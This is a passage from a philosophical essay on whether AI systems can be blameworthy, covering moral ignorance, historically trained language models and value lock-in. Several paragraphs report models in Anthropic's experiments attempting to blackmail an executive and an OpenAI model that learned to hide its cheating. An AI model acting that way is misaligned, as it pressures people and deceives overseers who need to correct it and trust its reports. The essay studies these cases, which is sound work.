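Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that no robot can be responsible, because engineers give robots their goals and a robot can't shed them. They compare a robot to a person who has been manipulated into having new values. Altehenger and colleagues answer that the best-known arguments about manipulation concern whether someone deserves harmful blame, and they don't claim that any machine deserves it. Attributability doesn't depend on how an agent came to have its values. A person may be ruthless because of a bad childhood or because evil neuroscientists interfered with his brain, and he is ruthless in either case.

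This is a good answer for Travis, because we already know that the ruthlessness is in him. With a machine, we may doubt whether the attitude is in it or in the people who made it. If a club puts up a sign refusing entry to foreigners, the contempt is the club's, not the sign's. Suppose the hospital's managers wrote a rule telling the booking agent to cancel this group's rides first, and the agent does nothing with the rule except apply it as instructed. The disregard then seems to be the managers', and the agent is more like the sign than like Travis.

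In case B nobody wrote such a rule. The agent learned its weighting from old records, and the people who made the records may have had no attitude to these patients either. They may have had too few drivers for one part of the city, year after year. The engineers who used the records may never have looked at the pattern. If these suppositions hold, any disregard for the patient would have to be the agent's.

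It would help to know whether the low weight also affects the agent's decisions outside the task where the agent learned it. The hospital could ask it to decide whom to phone back first, or whose complaint to pass on, with no instructions about priority. If patients like this one come last there too, the weighting is part of how the agent treats people in general, as an attitude is. If it appears only in cancellations, it is more like a bad entry in a table. Neither result would excuse the developers, as Altehenger and colleagues acknowledge. Designers and users may also be blameworthy, and finding the attitude in the agent doesn't reduce their blame.

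### Whether it holds for language models

Altehenger and colleagues apply the reward theory to systems that learn by reinforcement, but the theory fits such a system best while the system is still learning. When developers train a language model this way, a separate program usually scores its answers and an algorithm then adjusts the model. The model needn't represent its own success the way Louis represents Ella's smile. Taken strictly, the reward theory also implies that a language model desires nothing once it stops learning on release, and that Tesber would lose its desire for profit when its makers switched off its learning, even though it went on driving exactly as before. This is a reason to doubt the theory, or at least its application to machines.

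On the functionalist theory, a released model can have desires, but it is harder to say which ones. A booking agent built on a language model may plan and persist in order to cut wasted journeys, then pursue the opposite aim tomorrow if the hospital changes its instructions. Its aim of cutting journeys then depends on something more basic, perhaps a disposition to do as it is told, so it isn't intrinsic. The agent can still be blameworthy for lacking a concern that would have stopped it. But its concern can also vary with its instructions, since the same model may play a ruthless dispatcher under one set and a devoted nurse under another. If the patient counts for little only when the instructions describe a ruthless dispatcher, the ruthlessness is a feature of the role. We can attribute it to the model only to the extent that it persists across many different instructions.

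Semler denies that existing systems have mental states, and doubts that they have them even on interpretivist views. On these views, roughly, a thing has beliefs and desires if crediting it with them is a good way to make sense of what it does. Altehenger and colleagues think that many systems fairly obviously pass this test, because we can reliably predict their behaviour in this way. Their case is stronger for Tesber than for a language model. Assuming that Tesber wants profit lets us predict almost everything it does, but few descriptions of what a language model wants predict its behaviour as well across different conversations.

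In Anthropic's experiments, some models tried to blackmail an executive. To decide whether those models are to blame, volitionists have to ask exactly what the models judged to be wrong, but attributionists don't. On the attributionist view, if the models took the executive to be real and understood what the threat would do to him, they gave his interests too little weight, whether or not they judged the act wrong. The doubt about roles applies here too, since a model may have been continuing a story in which blackmail was the expected next move.

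### The verdicts on cases A and B

In case A the cancellation shows no disregard for the patient, and the desire-based account usually gives the same result. Even if we gave the agent a strong desire that patients get their dialysis, it would still cancel this ride, because it believes the patient doesn't need it. The lack of such a desire therefore doesn't explain the cancellation.

The account needs a standard of how much concern morality requires, with blame only for falling short of it. Without one, the agent seems to be to blame for the cancellation, since an agent that cared still more might have rung the ward first. By the same reasoning, the father who innocently gave his daughter poisoned chocolate is to blame, since a father anxious enough to test every bar would have found the poison. An agent that relies on records which are nearly always right probably shows enough concern, but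 one that rings the ward about other patients and not about this patient does not.

In case B, if the agent gives little weight to the patient's health itself, both here and in other decisions, it is blameworthy in the attributability sense, just as a clerk would be. This is so even though the agent never classed the act as wrong and got the weighting from old records. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson-King (2023) reach a related conclusion about decision-making algorithms. They think these algorithms can show too little care for certain groups, and that even resentment and indignation can be appropriate responses.

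Altehenger and colleagues go no further than disapproval, which is sensible for anyone who accepts Watson's distinction. The agent had no chance to acquire better values, so even if it could suffer, it would be hard to show that it deserves to. Scanlon, Smith and Talbert can't take this middle position. They would have to either hold the agent accountable like a human wrongdoer or deny that it makes the evaluative judgments that responsibility depends on.

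### What blaming a machine could achieve

Even if disapproval of the agent in case B is fitting, it may seem pointless because the agent won't feel ashamed. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that blaming AI systems can be worthwhile even if no such system is ever blameworthy. They don't defend blame as retribution, because they see no value in making the guilty suffer and doubt that blame could harm present systems. But when we condemn slaveholders who died long ago, we protest against what they did, show where we stand and teach one another to see such wrongs, all without needing a reply from the slaveholders. Blame also helps people manage their relationships. An employer who finds that his butler has been careless with the staff plan gives the job to someone else, and he might do the same with a scheduling program that put bargain-hunting ahead of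 the plan.

They also think that blame could improve a system that learned from it, and that this might work better than it does with people in one respect, because weakness of will wouldn't get in the way. That is too hopeful, because a system may learn only to hide what it is blamed for, as OpenAI's cheating model did, and people who fear blame hide things too.

Altehenger and Menges doubted that language models could discuss their own conduct with people, because the models can't explain or justify how they reached their decisions and it is unclear whether they can ask for forgiveness. The first reason still has some force, since it remains doubtful that models' written reasoning shows what influenced them. People can still discuss among themselves what a system did.

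Much of this can be achieved without blaming the machine. A pedestrian can protest to the manufacturer that no car should put speed before her safety, and the manufacturer can at least recall the cars. Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a system may distract people from the real culprit, and that this can outweigh the reasons for blaming it. They add that sometimes there is no other culprit, or none within reach when the victim needs someone to take his side. In case B, the people who chose to train the booking agent on the old records are within reach. A complaint that named only the agent would miss them, and they are the ones who could choose different records next time.

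## Whether ignorance of right and wrong excuses as ignorance of fact does

Volitionists excuse the agent in case B because it doesn't believe that cancelling the ride is wrong. Attributionists blame it because it knows what the cancellation will do to the patient. They disagree partly about whether someone who has all the facts right can still be excused for not knowing that an act is wrong. Aristotle thought not, because he held that people deserve blame for not knowing what they ought to do.

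Rosen (2003) defended the opposite view, the *Parity Thesis*, in *Culpability and Ignorance*. On this view, a person who does wrong from ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant, whether she is ignorant of a fact or of right and wrong. Moral ignorance therefore doesn't always excuse, because it can be a person's own fault. But if it isn't her fault, it excuses her as fully as the host's ignorance of the arsenic excuses the host.

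### The Sumerian lord

Rosen's main example is an ancient slaveholder. As Rosen describes the ancient Near East, everyone there agreed that it was bad to be a slave, just as it was bad to be ill, but it never occurred to anyone to object to slavery on principle. An ordinary Sumerian lord buys people who have defaulted on their debts, makes them work without pay and separates families when it suits him. He knows that they are human beings like himself. He may also be as reflective, and as concerned to do right, as anyone could ask. Rosen thinks it would have taken "a moral genius" to see that slavery was wrong. His argument runs roughly as follows:

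1. Someone who does wrong because he is ignorant of a fact is not to blame if he did everything that we could reasonably require of him to find out. Ed, who wandered onto unmarked private land, is an example.
2. The same rule applies to someone who does wrong because he doesn't know that it is wrong.
3. The lord did everything that we could reasonably require of him to find out whether slavery was wrong.
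4. So the lord is not to blame for keeping slaves, although it is a grave wrong.

Rosen thinks we should feel a kind of sorrow about this. Because the lord is innocent, our anger turns from him to things like history and human nature, which are not proper objects of anger.

Rosen adds a more recent example because a reader may suspect that we excuse the lord only because he lived so long ago. In 1952, an American father saves to send his sons to college but not his daughters. He grew up believing that daughters have no claim to such support, and so did everyone he takes seriously. When he later sees how unfair he was, he should apologize. But Rosen compares him to a careful driver who has injured a pedestrian through no fault of his own, and whose victim has a moral duty to forgive him. Rosen says the same of President Truman, supposing that Truman was wrong to order the bombing of Hiroshima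 but had weighed both sides as carefully as the decision required.

The thesis has a consequence that is hard to accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the thesis to the German policemen of Battalion 101, who shot Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942. Any policeman who didn't know that he was doing wrong would be to blame for the massacre if his ignorance was his own fault, but not otherwise.

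### Choosing not to know

Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1994 that philosophers are too ready to believe in blameless moral ignorance. Slavery benefited the free men and women of ancient Greece, so they had a motive not to look closely at whether it was right. They didn't know it was wrong, but that doesn't show they couldn't have known. She thinks such ignorance is often *affected*, meaning that a person chooses not to know something morally important that she could easily have known. She also denies that a culture can do people's thinking for them. A culture continues only because individuals choose to carry it on, and they are responsible for those choices.

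*Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (Mason and Wilson, 2017) gives a modern example of affected ignorance. A newspaper editor demands an exclusive story from her reporters, who get it by hacking phones, and she avoids any conversation with them about their methods. She can later say truthfully that there was a lot she didn't know, but she is hardly innocent.

Benson's *Culture and Responsibility* gives the most detailed reply to Moody-Adams. Aristotle had the usual reasons not to examine slavery, but he examined it anyway. He saw that there might be objections, rejected the conventional defences, and still concluded that some slavery was natural. This is hard to describe as a choice not to know. Benson adds that oppression hides the evidence against itself, since an aristocrat who had little personal contact with slaves had little chance to learn what they were capable of.

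Benson's other example is a slave who has grown up accepting slavery. To question it, he would first have to see that people had set it up and could change it, when everyone around him treated it as a fact of nature. Benson expects Moody-Adams to say that we should forgive such a man but not excuse him. He answers that we forgive people because they apologize and repent, and that if what we asked of someone was exceptionally hard, that is a reason to blame him less in the first place.

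Benson seems right that affected ignorance is not the full explanation. Even if it were, the Parity Thesis would survive, because Rosen can agree that someone who chose not to know is to blame for not knowing. Moody-Adams casts doubt only on how many slaveholders were like Rosen's Sumerian lord.

### A loving father who is wrong about his daughter

The father of 1952 is a harder case for her, since he may not have avoided anything. He is also a hard case for attributionists. Mason and Wilson point out that he loves his daughter and wants only good for her, so his treatment of her need not show that he cares too little. They look for the fault in how he came to believe that women are suited to different roles in life.

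They argue that ignorance is culpable if it results from a flawed will, and that a vice is such a flaw. A vice need not aim at anything bad. A person who wants to know the truth still has an intellectual vice if that wish is too weak or fleeting, or always gives way to her comfort. Such vices can make a person morally ignorant without her knowingly doing anything wrong, and a whole society can share them.

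Rosen could object that the father treats his belief about daughters as obvious, as everyone does with some beliefs, and that failing to question the obvious is not a vice. Mason and Wilson could reply that an attitude can be a vice even if it is normal. But they would also have to show that the father would have realized he was wrong if he had cared more about the truth. That is plausible in 1952, when other people were making the case for equality, and much less plausible in Sumer. Like Moody-Adams's argument, theirs does not refute parity, because if it succeeds, the father's ignorance is his own fault.

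The father's mistake may not be purely moral either. Mason and Wilson describe it as a mistake about his daughter's "capabilities and rights", and a belief about someone's capabilities is factual. They admit that the line between moral and factual mistakes is hard to draw. Rosen avoids the difficulty by stipulating that the father's view doesn't depend on bad science.

George Sher's account of forgetfulness, in his 2009 book on responsibility without awareness, also bears on these cases. He holds that a person can be to blame for a wrong he didn't recognise if he had evidence that it was wrong, fell below some standard in failing to see this, and failed because of what makes him the person he is. The lord's failure probably does come from his upbringing and values. It is less clear whether he had the evidence. He saw the families he separated, but nobody had taught him to take their grief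 as a sign that he was doing wrong.

### Harman's reply

Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, thinks that people who know the facts of what they are doing often have enough evidence that it is wrong. She also rejects the inference that moral ignorance excuses because factual ignorance does, which is central to Rosen's argument.

Anne puts cyanide in Bill's coffee, blamelessly thinking that it is sugar. Rosen takes such cases to show that ignorance excuses, but Harman asks what exactly Anne is ignorant of. We could draw either of two rules from her case:

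- An agent who is ignorant of *every fact that makes her act wrong* is to blame only if she is to blame for that ignorance.
- An agent who is ignorant *that her act is wrong* is to blame only if she is to blame for that ignorance.

Anne's case supports the first rule, but that rule doesn't cover the lord, because he knows that he is enslaving people. Rosen needs the second rule, and Anne's innocence gives no independent reason to accept it. According to Harman, Anne is innocent because nothing in her state of mind could be a ground for blame. The lord's knowledge that he is enslaving someone is such a ground.

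Harman also generalises Guerrero's point about people who act despite their doubts. She argues that if anything excuses, it is false belief, not mere ignorance. Someone who thinks her spoon is equally likely to hold sugar or cyanide, and uses it anyway, is to blame however she came to be unsure.

Harman proposes instead that we have a moral obligation to believe the moral truths relevant to what we do. A person can fail to meet it even after thinking carefully and listening to the other side. Harman imagines a ruthless businessman whose brother criticizes his methods. The criticism bothers him, and he discusses it at length, but he concludes that the economy does best when companies maximize profits. FitzPatrick assumed that a man like Mr. Potter must have neglected to think, since the question isn't hard. Harman answers that most moral questions are hard in that sense. She would still blame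 the businessman for both his belief and his actions, and she suggests that the same thing may be wrong with both, namely that he cares too little about the people he hurts. According to Sliwa, Harman has since argued that moral ignorance makes matters worse, because the morally ignorant wrongdoer doesn't even see the reasons against her act, while the ordinary one sees them but isn't moved.

The main objection is that the businessman's belief may be reasonable on his evidence, and that we can't blame people for reasonable beliefs. Harman first answers that his belief isn't reasonable, because being taken in by a bad argument doesn't justify believing its conclusion. This answer relies on her claim about how much evidence people have, which she says is controversial and doesn't defend. Her second answer is that even if the belief were justified, he would be to blame for it. He would then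 have had the bad luck to become, in some respects, a morally bad person.

A critic may add that nobody can be at fault for failing to think of something. Harman's counterexample is a person who smells gas during a blackout and lights a match to find her way out. She could have realized what might happen, though no particular step would have guaranteed it. The example is convincing, but she already knows that gas explodes and only has to connect that fact with the smell. The lord would have to arrive at a principle he had never heard anyone state.

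Harman is right that cases like Anne's don't establish parity, but they don't refute it either. Rosen also argues for parity on the ground that we can't reasonably demand of the lord what only a genius could do. Volitionists and attributionists already disagree about whether blame requires a reasonable demand, and examples don't settle that disagreement. Sliwa notes that the case of Rosen's lord has the same structure as that of Harman's Max, who believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people for his Mafia "family", yet the two sides report opposite intuitions. She proposes that moral ignorance may lessen blame without removing it, which would let us think somewhat better of the lord than of a slaveholder who knew that slavery was wrong.

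### JoJo

*Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (Wolf 1987) describes JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. He grows up at his father's side, takes him as a model, and as an adult has people imprisoned or tortured on a whim. He does this because he wants to, and when he reflects on the kind of person he is, he approves. On many theories, an agent is responsible if her acts come from a self that she endorses. Wolf thinks that JoJo meets this condition and still isn't responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong. She calls the missing condition sanity.

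Wolf relies on readers to share her reaction, and perhaps they don't. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports experimental data on people's intuitions about JoJo that do not seem to support her claim. She could answer that people who call JoJo blameworthy may only mean that he is cruel, which she needn't deny. But her case would then depend more on an argument about fairness than on the example.

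JoJo and the lord both fail to see that they are doing wrong, but their cases differ. Rosen supports parity by pointing out that traditional legal tests for insanity contain a restricted version of his principle, since they clear a defendant whose mental disease kept him from knowing that his act was wrong. The insanity defence, however, concerns whether a person is able to see that an act is wrong, whereas the lord's defence is that his belief was reasonable given the evidence he had. Rosen describes the lord as a reflective man who cares about doing right.

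We can tell the two apart by imagining that someone gives each man a good argument against slavery. If the lord recognizes that the argument is good, then on Rosen's view he had an excuse until that day and has none afterwards. JoJo has heard his victims' objections for years and seen nothing in them, so a lack of evidence doesn't excuse him. If he can't respond to any moral reason, he is exempt, like the two-year-old with the arsenic.

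Whether a person can see moral reasons and whether his moral belief is reasonable are independent questions. Mr. Potter was able to see moral reasons, but his belief was unreasonable. A man who has no idea why cruelty matters might reasonably accept what the wisest people in his city tell him about slavery. In *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, Husak (2025) makes a related complaint about David Brink's theory of culpability, arguing that a theory built on a person's competence to respond to norms can't account for the difference that ignorance of wrongdoing makes.

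Inability can also be partial. Benson thinks that cultures affect people's moral abilities in some areas and not others, so a slave who can't see what is wrong with slavery may still be responsible for how he treats his friends. He has an excuse for one kind of wrong but isn't exempt in general. JoJo may be such a man if he keeps his promises to his friends because he sees that he ought to.

### An agent that has all the facts

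The agent in case B is right about every fact that matters, so it can escape blame only through moral ignorance or through exemption. Before applying either, the hospital should check whether the agent gives the patient little weight because of a factual mistake. If the agent cancels his ride because it wrongly expects dialysis to help patients like him less, then it is factually ignorant. Even Harman allows that a false moral belief isn't blameworthy if it rests on an innocent mistake of fact.

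Suppose the agent makes no such mistake and can respond to moral reasons. If parity fails, its moral ignorance doesn't excuse it. It knows that the patient will miss dialysis, which is all the knowledge Harman requires for blame. It was unlucky to learn its values from bad records, as Max was unlucky to be involved with the Mafia, but that bad luck doesn't excuse it either.

If moral ignorance excuses as factual ignorance does, whether the agent is excused depends on how it acquired its moral beliefs and why it has kept them. It acquired the weighting before it could examine anything, so it was no more negligent than the Sumerian lord. But if its instructions include the hospital's rule that all dialysis patients have equal priority, and it receives complaints from this patient's district every month, it is closer to Thomas Jefferson, whom Rosen contrasts with the lord because Jefferson had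 the case against slavery in front of him. Rosen would still ask whether the agent ignored these signs while judging that it shouldn't. Mason and Wilson would ask whether it ignored them because it cared too little about getting the matter right.

It also matters whether the agent believes the cancellation is permissible or has never considered the question. If it has never considered the question, it does not know that the act is wrong but has no false belief about it. If Harman is right that only false belief could excuse, the agent then has no excuse even on a repaired version of Rosen's view.

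| The agent in case B | If parity holds | If parity fails |
|---|---|---|
| It can respond to moral reasons, and believes the cancellation permissible with no sign that it is wrong | Excused | To blame |
| It can respond to moral reasons, but ignored signs that its weighting was wrong | To blame if ignoring them was its own fault | To blame |
| It cannot respond to moral reasons at all | Exempt | Exempt |

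The agent protects other patients' treatment, which is some evidence that it can respond to reasons of health, though it may only be following a pattern. Developers could show it two files that differ only in the patients' backgrounds and ask whether the difference justifies cancelling one ride. If the agent sees that the difference doesn't, and from then on treats other patients like him equally without further prompting, it probably had the ability all along. If it accepts every correction but makes the same mistake with the next patient, it is more like JoJo, at least with this group.

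Anyone who defends the agent by pointing to its training therefore has to say how the training affected it. If the old records misled an agent that could have understood better, the defence depends on the Parity Thesis. If the records left it unable to see moral reasons at all, the defence works without the thesis, but then the agent deserves no credit for the rides it keeps.

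## Systems that learned their morality from the past

People use their upbringing as an excuse in two ways. The Sumerian lord can say that nobody he knew gave him a reason to think slavery was wrong. JoJo can say that growing up beside a sadist left him unable to recognise such reasons. Training does for a machine some of what an upbringing does for a person. Whether either defence applies to a machine depends on how it gets its moral judgments.

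### Where a model's judgments come from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, usually ranging from old books to recent web pages. Slave traders and abolitionists both wrote some of that text, and the model learns to continue the writing of either. The developers then train it on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people or other programs prefer. This training largely determines which attitudes from the text guide the model's answers, and the developers choose those attitudes at a particular date.

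The training method also affects a model's moral positions. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers trained models to favour one side of social questions. On family and relationship values, training against a position with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, raised the share of opposing answers by 25 percentage points. DPO, which adjusts a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, raised it by only 10. Engineers often choose between such methods based on cost or stability, so they can change a model's moral positions without seeing the choice as a moral one.

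Jiang and colleagues, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021; journal version 2025), made the most direct attempt to teach a model morality. They trained their model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations from existing datasets, including one on racism and sexism, and kept the crowdworkers' verdicts unchanged. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Delphi did far better than GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a few examples. GPT-3's training text must have contained plenty of moral argument, but that did not bring its answers into line with the crowdworkers' verdicts. The comparison used a 2020 model, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

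Delphi learned the morality its labellers held when they labelled its data. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Delphi also mixed medical advice and religious rules with moral judgments, because it called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with an allergy and told a Mormon not to drink coffee. Children also hear "bad" about both hot stoves and hitting people, but they later learn the difference. If a system never learns it, saying that the system doesn't know an act is *wrong* is misleading, because it has no separate idea of wrongness to apply or misapply.

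### How far training resembles an upbringing

Children and models both acquire norms before they can assess them. But a child has sources of evidence that his parents don't control. A slaveholder's son knows from experience what a beating feels like, and he may have played with a slave's child before anyone told him not to. A language model has only its text and its rewards, so anything it could use to criticise its training must come from that training. In this respect, upbringing is a stronger excuse for a model than for a person.

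In another respect, the ignorance excuse is much weaker for most models. The slaveholder's son may never hear a slave speak freely, but most models learn from text that includes the memoirs of people who escaped from slavery, so few have been exposed to only a narrow range of views.

A person's upbringing also excuses him less as he gets older, because he has had time to reconsider it. Most models don't get that chance because they stop learning on release, so somebody else has to correct them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that researchers have put much more work into updating the facts a model has learned than into updating its values.

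Developers can train the same model design on texts from different eras, which is a little like raising the same man once in Sumer and once in modern Europe. According to talkie-lm's model page, *talkie 13b*, talkie-1930 learned only from English text published before 1931, and its developers also released a twin that learned from modern text, with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation. If the twin condemns a practice that talkie-1930 defends, the difference in their texts is the likely explanation. This would show that a system of this design could have learned better, but not that talkie-1930, as it now is, could work out the truth for itself. Similarly, the fact that modern Europeans condemn slavery doesn't show that a Sumerian lord could have worked out that it was wrong.

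### Models whose text stops at a date

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls such systems "vintage" language models and compares using one to talking to someone from the past. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on text from 1700 to 1913, and mentions a family of models called Ranke-4B with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) is about a similar model for classical Chinese.

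The best evidence of these models' moral verdicts comes from *Time Machine Experiments*, in which Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie-1930 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They turned twelve questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences. A question from 1936 became a sentence about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both, with a blank for the verdict. Other questions concerned contraception, the death penalty, abortion, and whether a school should employ an openly homosexual teacher. For each sentence they sampled 25 verdicts, each with a reason, and generated one more by always choosing the most likely next word. They then picked a representative answer, giving priority to the side that appeared most often in the model's answers.

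The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. Talkie-1930 called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It called hitting a misbehaving child "justifiable", though its answers on that question were divided. The contrast is partly due to the study's design, since Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested questions. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to take a side, because in 94 of 300 preliminary answers it had commented on the question instead.

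It is less clear that talkie-1930's answers reflect the views of people of its time. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls first conducted between 1936 and 1969, and the model agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. Random guessing would match four on average. The polls were taken after the model's text was written, which may explain some of the disagreement, but Yakura and colleagues also stress that the people who wrote and published were not typical. Surviving text contains little from poor and marginalised people, who often had the most to say against the norms of the day. A model that learns from it is like Benson's aristocrat, who rarely met the people whose lives would have shown him his mistake.

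Some of the prejudice also takes the form of false factual claims. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "the Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The larger one imitated a demographic report and invented its figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, 82,000 Jews in the whole province. This is one sample from a prompt that named the topic, and when given a neutral news opening, the larger model wrote a birth notice. But the example illustrates why it is hard to find moral ignorance in people or machines without factual error, since people who defend an unjust practice usually have false statistics to support it.

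It is also unclear whether such models hold these views at all. A model can continue a newspaper column in the same style without having an attitude toward anyone. When asked the same question 25 times, talkie-1930 mostly took the same side, which is weak evidence of a settled disposition.

### Isolated, correctable or imposed

Suppose all these systems do have moral attitudes, and one of them defends slavery. Whether it has the lord's excuse depends on what its training text contained and what its developers did afterwards.

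Old text can contain criticism of the norms of its time, so learning only from old text doesn't necessarily make a system's ignorance *isolated*. The corpus that Luo and colleagues used includes British parliamentary debates, and Parliament argued about slavery for decades. A model trained on that corpus that defended slavery would be more like Jefferson than like the lord. Even on questions where the norms changed later, old text may contain principles that count against the old norms. People who talked to talkie-1930 pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but denied it to particular groups. FitzPatrick's Mr. Potter similarly accepted a rule about evidence in business but didn't apply it to his moral beliefs.

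The criticism may also leak into a model's training. Luo and colleagues found that their model had some information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act, because their filter had dated some journals by their first issue and let later issues through. Such leaks were rare. In a test of recall, a version of the model gave correct information about at most 0.6% of 1,168 events after 1913, against about 20% of 576 earlier ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that values are harder to check than events, and further training may bring in more later values. Talkie-1930 was trained to hold a conversation partly on etiquette manuals and partly on the preferences of another language model acting as judge. Yakura and colleagues describe the version they tested as instruction-tuned in one place and as having no such tuning in another, so it is uncertain how much of what it says about equality comes from before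 1931. Luo and colleagues built their model's training answers only from words in old documents, apart from a short list of function words, but Claude Opus wrote questions to go with them.

A system isolated enough to have the lord's excuse would have to be trained only on text from before anybody objected, and there is very little of that. TimeCapsuleLLM, a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, could not correctly describe and date any of 394 events from before its cut-off. A model trained on everything that survives from Sumer would be even weaker. At present, the systems most likely to qualify as isolated are too limited for anyone to think of blaming them.

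If the system's training text included the criticism, its ignorance is *available for correction*. This is true of most current models and, less obviously, of the historical models in *ProgressGym*. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made these models, one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, by training Llama 3, a modern model, further on old text. If the thirteenth-century model defends serfdom, it can't be excused on the ground that its training never included the objections, though it may have lost some of them. Volitionists will still ask whether it ever judged its view to be wrong. Capacitarians will ask whether it could have used the criticism when it mattered, which requires more than the criticism having been somewhere in its training text.

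A developer might instead reward a model for dismissing the objections to slavery whenever they came up, which would make its ignorance *imposed*. The model would be like a boy whose tutor teaches him that abolitionists are liars and punishes him for repeating what they say. The boy has heard the criticism, so he isn't isolated, but he has a better excuse than Jefferson, who was free to think about it. Once he grows up and leaves, he can start to doubt what his tutor taught him, but the model can't leave its training behind, because the training has altered the model itself.

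This training is objectionable because the criticism it teaches the model to resist is sound. Developers also train models to hold firm against arguments for racism, using the same methods and with the same effect on the model's openness. Nobody thinks that a person raised to find such arguments worthless is ignorant of anything. So we can't tell from the method alone that ignorance was imposed. We also have to know which side was right, and people in the period often didn't know that.

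Imposed ignorance can take two forms, and only the first gives the model JoJo's defence. Training may have destroyed the model's ability to recognise the objection, in which case the model is exempt, at least on this subject. Or the model may still recognise the objection internally but have learned not to act on it. If researchers found the objection active inside the model when it made the decision, they would have reason to deny that it was ignorant, and those who think dormant beliefs are enough for blame could blame it. In either case the developer performed a benighting act, and unlike most such acts it was probably deliberate.

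### Freezing the norms of the present

Earlier societies corrected some of their moral mistakes because critics persuaded other people. Qiu and colleagues fear that AI systems could interfere with this by learning the values of their time and reinforcing them in millions of conversations. They call the result *lock-in*, and *ProgressGym* is their attempt to study it with 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. They represent a model's values by a list of 19 numbers, based on its answers to thousands of questions. Three tests use the nine centuries as time steps:

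- In PG-Follow, a system has to keep up with values as they change.
- In PG-Predict, it has to come close to the values of later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, it also influences the simulated people it learns from, and scores well if their values still develop toward those of later centuries.

The simplest method they try retrains the system on each century's preferences. Another forecasts future preferences and trains on the forecast. For each pair of possible answers, a preference is +1 or −1, depending on which answer people favour. Their second-order method assumes that the latest change will continue at the same rate, so the forecast for two centuries ahead is

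> 3 × (this century's preference) − 2 × (last century's preference).

If people favoured the second answer last century and favour the first now, this gives 3 + 2, or 5, a much stronger preference for the first. If they favoured the first in both centuries, it gives 3 − 2, or 1, which is no change. The method can therefore only speed up a change that has already begun, so a practice that everybody has always accepted remains acceptable however far ahead the method extrapolates. It would also speed up a change for the worse, since Qiu and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about which direction is progress.

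The results don't show that forecasting works better than simple retraining. In PG-Predict, forecasting scored 29.5 against 23.3 for retraining with reinforcement learning, but 30.1 against 31.7 with DPO. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models reflect real trends in values only to a limited extent.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models. This may be a sign that lock-in is already happening, with models learning people's beliefs and feeding them back, but the new releases may also have brought in new users with different purposes. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes two experiments, with 15,985 exchanges, in which people talked to models programmed with either duty-based or utilitarian principles. Their moral inclinations and views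 on policy moved toward the model's. By contrast, the 121 people who talked to talkie-1930 came away with a lower opinion of the past but showed little sign of reconsidering their own values. They knew that the model's text was about a century old. People are presumably less wary of a model that shares the mistakes of their own time.

Lock-in would worsen future people's morals and also make them less responsible for the wrongs that result. Rosen holds that moral ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for it. People who seldom hear critics have fewer chances to become blameworthy by ignoring an objection they believe they should consider.

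### Mistakes that everybody shares

Some of what nearly everyone accepts today is probably wrong. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Evan Williams on the possibility that a moral catastrophe is under way unnoticed. If there is one, today's models have probably learned to accept it, and so have their developers and users.

These models would not be quite in the lord's position, because their training text may include writings by a few people who already make the right objection. But further training generally rewards answers that most raters approve of, which teaches a model to discount those few. The model's ignorance would be partly correctable and partly imposed by training, though nobody would have meant to impose it. There is no obvious remedy. Using a wider range of raters helps only if some of them see the mistake. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that people's moral preferences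 shift over time, while most methods treat them as fixed, and asks which of a person's changing preferences a system should follow.

In January 2026, Anthropic published principles for its model Claude that address this problem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes them as a move away from training the model on a simple list of rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses "good values" to mean real care and the practical wisdom to apply it, rather than a fixed set of correct values. Mossart, in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, quotes Anthropic's statement that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving". Anthropic also calls the constitution "no doubt flawed in many ways".

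Anthropic currently wants Claude to put not undermining human oversight above its own ethics, because current models can make mistakes. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic as saying that "we worry that our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail". Oversight protects people against a model whose values are worse than theirs. It does much less about a mistake that the overseers share, since they have no reason to correct it until they notice it. Oversight lets them change the model at that point, but the rule would also restrain a model that noticed the mistake first.

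According to an essay in Lawfare, the document reflects the values of Western liberal democracies and calls for "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, which means Claude sets out the different views instead of arguing for one. In 1850, a model with this instruction would have presented both sides of the argument about slavery, which sounds damning but would also have put the abolitionists' case to many slaveholders who had never listened to it.

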